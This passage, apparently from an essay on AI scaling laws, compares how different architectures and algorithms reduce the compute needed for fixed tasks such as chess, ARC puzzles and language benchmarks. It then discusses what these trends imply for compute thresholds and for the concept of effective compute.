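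Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, found a clearer difference. They trained LSTMs and transformers to predict the next moments of sound in 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands. The compute exponents were 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the transformer. Halving the loss above the floor (the lowest loss that scaling could reach) took about 64 times as much compute for the LSTM and 34 times as much for the transformer. The LSTM was better at small sizes, but they expected the transformer to overtake it as both grew. Both seemed to have the same floor, which suggests that it depends on the recordings rather than the network.

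Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, compared ten designs at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The standard transformer scaled best, although it wasn't always the best at a given size. The Performer, which replaces attention with an approximation that needs less computation, improved its score for predicting text by only 2.7 per cent between the medium and large versions, compared with 8.4 per cent for the transformer. ALBERT, which reuses the same parameters in every layer, got worse as it grew.

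Models of every size in that study trained for the same number of steps, and each design followed much the same scaling plan. A design that needed a different plan would therefore look worse than it is. Tay and colleagues say they scaled their largest mixture-of-experts model badly and advise readers not to rely on its results. They also found that some designs predicted text well but did much worse on tests of language understanding, so an improvement in loss may not carry over to abilities.

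### Mixture-of-experts models

Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts models give a constant twofold gain, based on earlier publications, because such models are hard to test at small scale. However, *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) reports that the advantage over ordinary transformers widens with model size and training budget. It also reports that the usual expert size was suboptimal at almost any budget, which suggests that earlier tests understated the gain. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) fits a power law in which the advantage rises with compute and is larger when the model activates a smaller share of its experts for each token.

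Estimates of the gain differ widely. According to Forethought, Krajewski and colleagues' published fit implies a gain of about 20 at 10^20 FLOP, while *Towards Greater Leverage* implies about 7 at 10^22. If the gain rises with compute, the larger run should have the larger gain, so at least one estimate must be wrong or depend on details of the models. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) works out theoretically when adding experts mostly changes the constant rather than the exponent.

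Because these models store more parameters than an ordinary transformer, any saving in training compute comes at the cost of more memory.

### Designs from 2025 and 2026

Gundlach's experiment used an LSTM from 2017, and newer recurrent designs do much better. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares transformers with the xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM. For the same compute, the best xLSTM is larger than the best transformer, trains on a similar amount of text, and performs better. This is probably because its recurrent step takes less compute than attention, which leaves more for a bigger model. The transformer's advantage over the 2017 LSTM therefore isn't evidence that attention beats recurrence in general.

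*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined attention with recurrence by replacing attention in three of every four layers of a 7-billion-parameter transformer with a modern recurrent layer. The hybrid reached the same loss as the transformer with 35 per cent fewer training tokens, and the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49 per cent fewer. These are compute-equivalent gains of about 1.5 times and 2 times, so the size of the gain depends on the measure of performance. The hybrid was worse at code and general question answering after the main phase of training, but it caught up after a further phase.

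Merrill and colleagues also trained hybrids and transformers with 60 million to about a billion parameters, using the same data and optimiser settings. They found no statistically reliable difference in the scaling exponents. The clearest difference was in the constant that governs how much data a model needs. They still project that the hybrid's saving in data will grow from about 1.3-fold at 1 billion parameters to 1.9-fold at 70 billion, because the data term matters more as models get larger. If the exponents and floors are equal, that growth must eventually level off. At 10^22 FLOP, they predict a loss of 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer, a difference within the margin of error.

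By contrast, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, claim to have changed the exponent without leaving the transformer family. They start training with a shallower network and, between halfway and four-fifths of the way through, copy its middle layers to make it deeper. Between blocks of layers, they also rescale the signal and add back an early version of the input. A growing network of this kind had a gain over a standard transformer of 1.30 at 10^18 FLOP and 1.55 at 10^20. The gain from the rescaling step alone rose from 1.12 to 1.25.

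To test the fit, they trained a network with 7.4 billion parameters, using eight times as much compute as the largest original experiment, and its loss was slightly below the prediction. They estimate its gain at 1.8 and project a gain of 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP, but both figures also rely on extrapolating the standard transformer's curve. The model matched a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with about a twentieth of the compute, although the training data differed and the GPT-3 score was an estimate.

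Chen and colleagues tuned each design separately. When they instead used the standard transformer's settings for the version with the rescaling step, its better exponent disappeared. Earlier researchers who found equal exponents may therefore have missed real differences. But poor tuning can also create an apparent difference, which is the main worry about the LSTM.

The table gives the rate at which each gain grows, calculated from the published exponents or from the gains at the two ends of the measured range.

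| Change of method | Source | Growth in the gain for each tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to modern transformer, text | Gundlach and colleagues | 1.9 times |
| LSTM to transformer, speech | Droppo and Elibol | 1.4 times |
| Older to modern transformer components | Gundlach and colleagues | 1.1 times |
| Standard to growing transformer | Chen and colleagues | 1.09 times |
| Adding only the rescaling step | Chen and colleagues | 1.06 times |

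Even if all these exponents are right, the gains from changes within the transformer family have so far depended far less on scale than the gain from replacing the LSTM with the transformer.

### From fitted curves to minimum scale

A fitted curve can show that a certain amount of compute is enough to reach a loss with a given recipe, but not that every recipe of the same kind needs that much. These experiments therefore put upper limits on the scale that transformers need, and the limits have fallen as researchers improved the recipe. The Chinchilla correction lowered them without changing the architecture. Anyone who defends the current-methods claim with a particular threshold has to allow for further improvements to the transformer or limit the claim to today's recipes.

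In one sense, the results support people who expect future methods to use a lot of compute too. The transformer gained more from extra compute than the LSTM did, so developers had more reason to use it. But the transformer also needed less compute than the LSTM to reach any loss in the measured range. Gundlach's fitted curves put the LSTM ahead only below about 10^13 FLOP, far less than any run used in the fit. If the next method resembles the transformer in both respects, developers will probably train it on as much compute as they can get, while the minimum compute needed for any given ability falls.

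A future method might instead be worse than the transformer at small scale and better only at very large scale, as the transformer was in Droppo and Elibol's speech experiments. Such a method would support the foreseeable-methods claim, because researchers would need a lot of compute to benefit from it or even to notice it. The historical record probably overrepresents methods of this type, because laboratories with growing budgets adopt whatever works best at large scale, and few people spend years improving a design that wins only at 10^16 FLOP. The modest 20-fold progress at that scale could therefore reflect a lack of effort as much as a lack of better methods, which matters when using these results to predict how long a cap on compute would hold.

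Byrnes expects a new kind of learner to need 1,000 times less compute than the language models of 2022. If the extrapolation is right, the largest gain came from replacing the LSTM with a well-proportioned transformer, which cut the compute needed to reach the same loss by a factor of about 1,300 at 2023 scale. That would be a precedent for a gain of 1,000, but only for matching a loss, and Byrnes is predicting general intelligence.

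The finding most relevant to the any-method claim may be that every design learns slowly from text. Hestness and colleagues note that, under favourable assumptions, theory predicts that error falls as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.5 or 1, but their language models had exponents between 0.06 and 0.09. Halving the error takes 4 times as much data with an exponent of 0.5 and about 39,000 times as much with an exponent of 0.066. They thought the potential gains were immense if somebody found a way to improve the exponent, but they hadn't found one.

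The exponent may be low because of the text itself. Merrill and colleagues model language prediction as many separate skills, a few common and most very rare. A learner picks up each skill only after seeing it enough times, so loss falls slowly because each new skill comes up less often than the last. If this is right, every learner that starts from the same text faces a similar slope in data, much as Feldman's rare categories limit every learner. A better learner could need fewer examples of each skill, which would lower the curve, but it would still need enough text for the rare skills to appear. A learner could do better by choosing its data. Gundlach and colleagues cite Sorscher and colleagues, who found that discarding redundant examples well enough can make error fall faster than any power law.

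These experiments do not establish a minimum amount of compute that applies to every method. All the networks compared learned by gradient descent, so they would probably all fail to learn patterns like parity. If ordinary text contains such patterns, comparing the LSTM, the transformer and the hybrid would not reveal it.

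## Fixed tasks solved with less compute

Controlled experiments compare methods at one moment, but researchers can also fix a task and track over the years the least compute anyone has used to solve it. Each new record sets an upper limit on the compute the task requires, and later results can only lower that limit.

### Chess on a desktop computer from 1994

IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 chips designed only for chess, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Coding Horror's *Chess* gives Deep Blue's speed as 200 million positions a second.

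In 2020 an experimenter estimated how slow a computer could be and still play chess at Kasparov's level if it ran Stockfish 8, a 2016 program with no neural network. Stockfish 8 searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions with formulas its developers tuned. The experimenter ran about 10,000 games between Stockfish and slower copies of itself or older programs, slowing each copy by limiting how many positions it could examine. The results gave each speed a rating on the Elo scale that chess players use, where a player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about 75% against them. The experimenter then used published speed tests of old processors to match each speed to a year.

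| Millions of instructions per second | Estimated rating of Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|
| 139,814 | 3,407 |
| 4,369 | 3,260 |
| 273 | 3,051 |
| 137 | 2,955 |
| 68 | 2,831 |
| 34 | 2,671 |
| 4.3 | 1,910 |

Stockfish reaches Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 at roughly 70 million instructions per second, the speed of a 100 MHz Intel 486, which was sold in desktop computers in 1994. On a 1995 Pentium, it examines about 6,200 positions a second, so it plays at Kasparov's level while examining less than a thirty-thousandth as many positions per second as Deep Blue did. The comparison is rough because the two programs do different work on each position.

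The experimenter didn't use a real 486, and the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. Modern processors examine about twice as many Stockfish positions per instruction as a 1990s Pentium, which would move the date a year or two later. The tests gave Stockfish 1 GB of memory, far more than a 486 had, though extra memory helps it only a little. Deep Blue's strength is also uncertain. The experimenter put it at 2,900, which Stockfish would need about 100 million instructions per second to match, but admitted that the figure was somewhat arbitrary. Even with these corrections, Stockfish would not need a supercomputer to match Deep Blue.

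A more serious limitation is that the experiment counts only the compute used during a game. Stockfish's developers tuned it on modern machines, and nobody has measured how much of its advantage depends on that. The result also varies with the program. Leela Chess Zero, which does use a neural network, needs about twice as much compute as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000 on a slow machine.

The experiment shows how much room for improvement there was in 1997, but not how much remains. Some problems never had much. The obvious method for adding two whole numbers is already close to the best, because a circuit needs at least one logic gate for every input digit and the standard circuit uses only a few per digit. Chess programs may by now be in a similar position. The experimenter guessed that future programs would gain less than a factor of 1,000 on very slow machines, and ratings do fall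 steeply at low speeds. Halving the speed lowers the rating by about 300 points at the bottom of the table, compared with 32 at the top. But the steep fall shows where Stockfish breaks down, and another program might break down only at lower speeds.

Better software has also made up for slower hardware outside chess. Ho and colleagues describe a similar test by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider on programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true. Programs from 2019 on hardware from 1999 solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019.

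### Seven million parameters on the ARC puzzles

Each of Chollet's ARC puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The original set is now called ARC-AGI-1, and ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set. Large language models did badly on these puzzles for years, so the success of some very small networks attracted a lot of attention in 2025.

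The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, by Wang and colleagues, has 27 million parameters and scored 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) describes this as a challenge to the conventional view that reasoning requires massive scale. The model learns from about 1,000 examples, without pretraining on text. It has two small transformers, one that updates its state at every step and one that updates less often. Wang and colleagues justified this design by comparing it with the brain. After each pass, the training program scores the model's answer, and the model continues from its previous state, for up to 16 rounds.

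ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested which of these features mattered. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports that the repeated rounds of scoring and revision raised accuracy from 19 to 39 per cent, while the two-speed design raised it only from 35.7 to 39 per cent. So most of the benefit came from letting the model improve its answer, and very little from the model's resemblance to a brain.

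Jolicoeur-Martineau then built the Tiny Recursive Model, a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. It keeps a draft answer and a working state. The network updates the working state several times, uses it to revise the draft, and repeats the cycle. On Sudoku it performs 42 layer computations per round, or 672 over 16 rounds, so it does a lot of arithmetic despite having few parameters. It scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records that it won first place among the 2025 papers.

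A bigger version, with four layers instead of two and fewer repetitions to keep the depth similar, solved 79.5 per cent of a set of very hard Sudokus, compared with 87.4 per cent for the two-layer version. The training set had only 1,000 puzzles, and the extra parameters probably made them easier to memorise, as Gwern's account of small datasets would predict. The figure of 1,000 understates the amount of training. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) used a version of the Sudoku test in which each puzzle came with 1,000 altered copies and training took 65,104 steps of 768 puzzles each. The paper's own model merges the draft and the working state into one. It gains 5.4 points on ARC-AGI-1, to about 50 per cent, but only half a point on ARC-AGI-2.

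CompressARC, which Isaac Liao and Albert Gu released in 2025, is smaller still, with about 76,000 parameters. It starts from random weights for each puzzle and trains only on that puzzle, searching for the shortest description of the puzzle's visible grids. The answer is part of that description. CompressARC solved 20 per cent of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. It is the closest practical relative of Solomonoff's idea that short programs predict best, although it searches only descriptions that one small network can express.

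All these models count as current methods, because they learn by gradient descent, and the two recursive models that Wang and Jolicoeur-Martineau tested on ARC are built from transformer layers. The Tiny Recursive Model reached 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a higher score than DeepSeek R1, o3-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro, with less than 0.01 per cent of the parameters of any of them. The result refutes a claim about one particular score, that reaching 45 per cent takes billions of parameters, which someone could have concluded from the language models available in 2025.

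Large models have since moved far ahead. ARC Prize verified a score of 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists 98.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. On ARC-AGI-2, large models have improved greatly since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.9 per cent, while the tiny ones remain below 10 per cent. No small network has come close to the top scores, so the evidence that compact models are enough covers only the lower half of the scale.

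The small networks are also specialized. Developers train them separately for Sudoku, mazes and ARC, and the networks can't hold a conversation or write code. Even on these tasks, they may use far more compute than necessary. An ordinary program of about a page, which tries digits and backtracks when it meets a contradiction, solves every Sudoku correctly.

### Images and text

AlexNet, a neural network, won the main image-recognition contest in 2012. Hernandez and Brown rebuilt popular image classifiers and measured how much compute each needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy. Gundlach and colleagues note that the requirement had fallen 44-fold by 2019, which means it halved about every 15 months for seven years. Hernandez and Brown also found a faster fall in translation, where a transformer from 2017 matched a system from 2014 with 61 times less compute.

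Better methods can also improve a network's performance without making it larger. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a network for reading handwritten digits that Yann LeCun and colleagues had published in 1989. He kept the same number of parameters but used modern training techniques, and the error rate fell by 60 per cent.

Text is harder to study this way, because few old models still run and most of them never took the same tests. Ho and colleagues, who worked from published scores on passages from Wikipedia and newspapers, assumed that each year's progress acts like a multiplier on the model's size and data, so that a model with N parameters in year Y performs like an older one with

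N_eff = N·e^(r(Y − Y₀))

parameters, where r is the yearly rate of progress and Y₀ a reference year. A similar formula holds for data, and the two rates add up because training compute depends on the product of parameters and data. They estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

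The fitted trend implies a total gain of 22,000-fold, but they never saw one model in their data match another with 10,000 times less compute. They also say they have no compelling evidence that anyone can train an extremely small model to match a much larger one by applying every modern technique. One reason is that gains can depend on scale.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects to the statistics. Leaving parameters aside, suppose that the loss L follows

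ln L = a − β·ln D − g·Y

where D is the amount of training data, β is the benefit of more data, and g is the yearly improvement when the amount of data stays the same. Effective data then grows at a rate of g/β a year. But developers choose D after they have seen how good their algorithms are. Suppose a developer with excellent algorithms can beat its rivals with modest amounts of data and sees no reason to use more. Models with a lot of data will then tend to have worse algorithms, the benefit of data will look smaller than it is, and the estimate of g/β will be too high. If the best developers use the most data instead, the estimate will be too low.

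In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45 per cent a year appeared as 93 per cent in the first situation and as 16.5 per cent in the second. Whether the estimate is too high or too low therefore depends on how developers behave, which nobody has measured directly. Experiments that keep the algorithm the same put β at about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Taken at face value, this gap suggests that Ho and colleagues overstate the yearly rate about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first pass, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their data.

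A full ninefold correction seems too large. It would divide the rate of progress by nine, which would reduce the gain over the whole period from 22,000-fold to about threefold. Yet in Gundlach's experiments, the modern transformer needed about six to eight times less compute than the LSTM even at an easy target and a tiny scale. The bias may well be real, but it can't account for most of the progress.

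### Faster estimates since 2023

Newer estimates use tests of ability instead of loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale. Their formula treats each score as the result of a contest between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty, so two models can be compared even if they never took the same test. They then assumed that

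capability = k·ln F + b

where F is training compute and b measures the quality of the algorithms. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

That figure depends heavily on k, which comes from only twelve models. The yearly factor is 4 using LLaMA 2 alone and 20 using LLaMA 3.1 alone, and it ranges from 1 to 50 overall. The method also assumes that better algorithms give the same gain at every scale, which the LSTM experiments contradict.

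MIRI's governance team took a more direct approach in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, the team listed the models that had reached the score with less compute than any earlier model. It used the slope of a line through those models to estimate how fast the required compute fell. The median across scores was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

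The table compares these estimates. Its last column shows how long it would take at each rate for a system that needs 10^26 FLOP today to fit under MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP.

| Fixed target | Period | Fall in compute each year | Years from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's accuracy on images | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 8.5 |
| Loss on text (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 4.4 |
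| Combined benchmarks (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | to 2025 | 6-fold | 2.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, median (MIRI) | 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 1.7 |
| Artificial Analysis index, weighted average (MIRI) | 2023–2025 | 60-fold | 1.1 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The figures for images and for loss cover pretraining only, while the benchmark figures also include everything developers do to a model afterwards. MIRI also distinguishes catching up from advancing. Catching up means reaching a known ability with less compute, and it is easier when better models exist to generate training data or serve as teachers for smaller ones. Under a cap nobody would train those better models, so a rate of 16 or 60 would probably overstate how fast the compute requirement fell. MIRI's treaty draft assumed threefold.

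Critics in the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also noted that the yearly rates for individual scores ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold, which suggests that a few unusual models strongly influence the results. They added that developers increasingly train for well-known benchmarks and that test questions leak into training data, so newer models may look better than they are. When MIRI removed two models that critics suspected of wasting compute, the average yearly rate fell from about 60-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. One critic who initially called the method unreliable later agreed that threefold was too low for catching up.

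Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate the trend. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took roughly a tenth of the training compute, and did better on the tests. The base versions of the two models, before any training in reasoning, have nearly equal abilities. But the newer model writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, so it costs more to use even though it is smaller. This offsets some of the saving in training.

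MIRI also predicted that within a year some model would reach 65 on the index after training on about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and gave an 80 per cent chance that the compute would fall within a factor of ten either way. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 in September 2025 after training on an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The year is now over, but Artificial Analysis has since changed the index. Its page *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* (2026) gives the leading model a score of only 58, so current scores cannot settle the prediction.

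### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Leading models don't usually take less compute to train as methods improve, because developers use the savings to build better models. GPT-5 may be an exception. Epoch AI, the research institute behind both of Ho's studies, concluded in 2025 that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than it had used for GPT-4.5 a few months earlier. Yet on the scale that Ho and colleagues built in 2025, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a gap about as large as a normal year's progress among the leading models.

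If Epoch is right, GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.5 in August 2025 without using more training compute. Training in reasoning probably explains the difference. Every model that advanced the frontier on this scale after October 2024 had it, but GPT-4.5 did not. As a result, GPT-5 uses more compute when it answers.

Whether GPT-5 is a clear example of solving the same tasks with less compute depends on how OpenAI made it. A commenter on MIRI's estimate suggested that GPT-5 might have been impossible without GPT-4.5, which took about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. If OpenAI used GPT-4.5 to teach GPT-5 or to write its training data, the total compute needed to produce GPT-5 from scratch includes both models' compute. People outside OpenAI can't tell whether it did.

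### Thresholds that expire and floors that nobody has found

There is strong evidence that compute thresholds based on current methods go out of date. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 21.5 on the version of the index that MIRI used. From then until July 2025, the training compute needed for a score of 20 fell 8.6-fold a year, or about 150-fold in total. That would reduce GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP to around 1.4 × 10^23, less than half of what GPT-3 used. One of the models on the trend line for a score of 25 was a 1.2-billion-parameter version of EXAONE 4.0. One critic could not explain how so small a model had done so well, and training aimed at the benchmarks might be part of the reason. Even so, a regulator who had written "GPT-4-level ability requires 10^25 FLOP" into law in 2023 would have had to revise it within about a year.

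The compute requirement has not visibly stopped falling in any of these cases. It can't fall forever, because at 16-fold a year the compute needed for DeepSeek's score would reach a single operation in about 20 years. There must be a floor somewhere above that, but a straight line on a logarithmic chart doesn't show where it is. The compute needed for a given chess rating or image accuracy could already be near its floor or a millionfold above it.

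There is also a selection effect, because researchers prefer to write about tasks on which there has been progress. Ho and colleagues report that Sherry and Thompson surveyed more than 100 families of algorithms of every kind. For problems of moderate size, 30 to 43 per cent had improved faster than computer hardware, and many had stagnated. Some of the stagnant families had presumably reached the best possible method, as addition did long ago. Others may have lost researchers' interest, and the record looks the same in both cases. People can also calculate the minimum resources needed for parts of a benchmark, such as the storage required to answer questions about unrelated facts.

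It is less clear whether the compute needed for an open-ended target falls as it does for a fixed one. Developers know what to leave out when building for a fixed task. Stockfish only has to handle chess, and a recursive model only has to handle grids. General intelligence, by any of the usual definitions, includes tasks that nobody has specified, so developers can't leave out whatever those tasks will need. This is a good reason for caution about the chess and ARC results, but it matters less for the Artificial Analysis index, which covers knowledge, mathematics, programming and software tool use. The compute needed for a fixed score on this index fell faster than the compute needed for recognising images, although the index is still a list of known tests that developers can prepare for.

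The strongest general systems have remained large. In MIRI's data, the model that reached the highest score with the least training compute still used about 12 times as much as GPT-3. We would expect this whether or not general ability needs scale, because a developer with a better method and a large budget will normally use both, and the resulting model will be at the top of the table even if a small one could do the same work. To find out whether scale is needed, somebody would have to spend years optimising a small general system with the effort that now goes into large ones.

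### Effective compute

Many forecasters combine better algorithms and bigger machines into one number, effective compute. If a method has a compute-equivalent gain of m over a reference method, then a training run of F FLOP counts as

E = F × m

effective FLOP. Ho and colleagues estimate that actual compute for language models grew about a millionfold between 2014 and 2023 while algorithms improved 22,000-fold, so effective compute grew 22-billion-fold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds the techniques that developers apply after pretraining and concludes that the best models improve as if their training compute were growing more than 30-fold a year. Of that, the physical growth is only four- or fivefold.

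Effective compute is useful for forecasting because it puts two sources of progress in the same units, but it is misleading as a measure of what a system needs. Suppose the reference method takes S FLOP to reach some target, and a new method takes S/m. The new run's effective compute is (S/m) × m = S. The same holds for any improvement, so every system that reaches the target has an effective compute of S by definition. The claim that the target needs S effective FLOP therefore follows from how the units are defined, and doesn't establish how much physical compute the target requires.

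Charts of effective compute could badly mislead readers if Byrnes's prediction came true. Suppose someone trained a generally intelligent system on 2 × 10^22 FLOP, as he thinks possible, and a transformer would have needed 10^27. The system would have used less physical compute than GPT-3, which would refute the claim that general intelligence needs scale. But a chart of effective compute would place it at 10^27, at the end of a long upward trend, and a reader might take it as another success for scaling.

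GPT-5 may already be a small example. With the average k from the LLaMA models, its lead over GPT-4.5 corresponds to a factor of e^(0.56/0.168), or about 28, in compute. The three families separately give factors from 16 to about 100. A chart of effective compute would show GPT-5 as a run about 28 times the size of GPT-4.5, though OpenAI probably used less compute to train it than GPT-4.5.

The multiplier, like any rate of improvement, also depends on the choice of reference method, so a threshold in effective FLOP has no meaning unless that method is specified. Even then, the threshold describes how the reference method behaves, not how much compute a different method would need.
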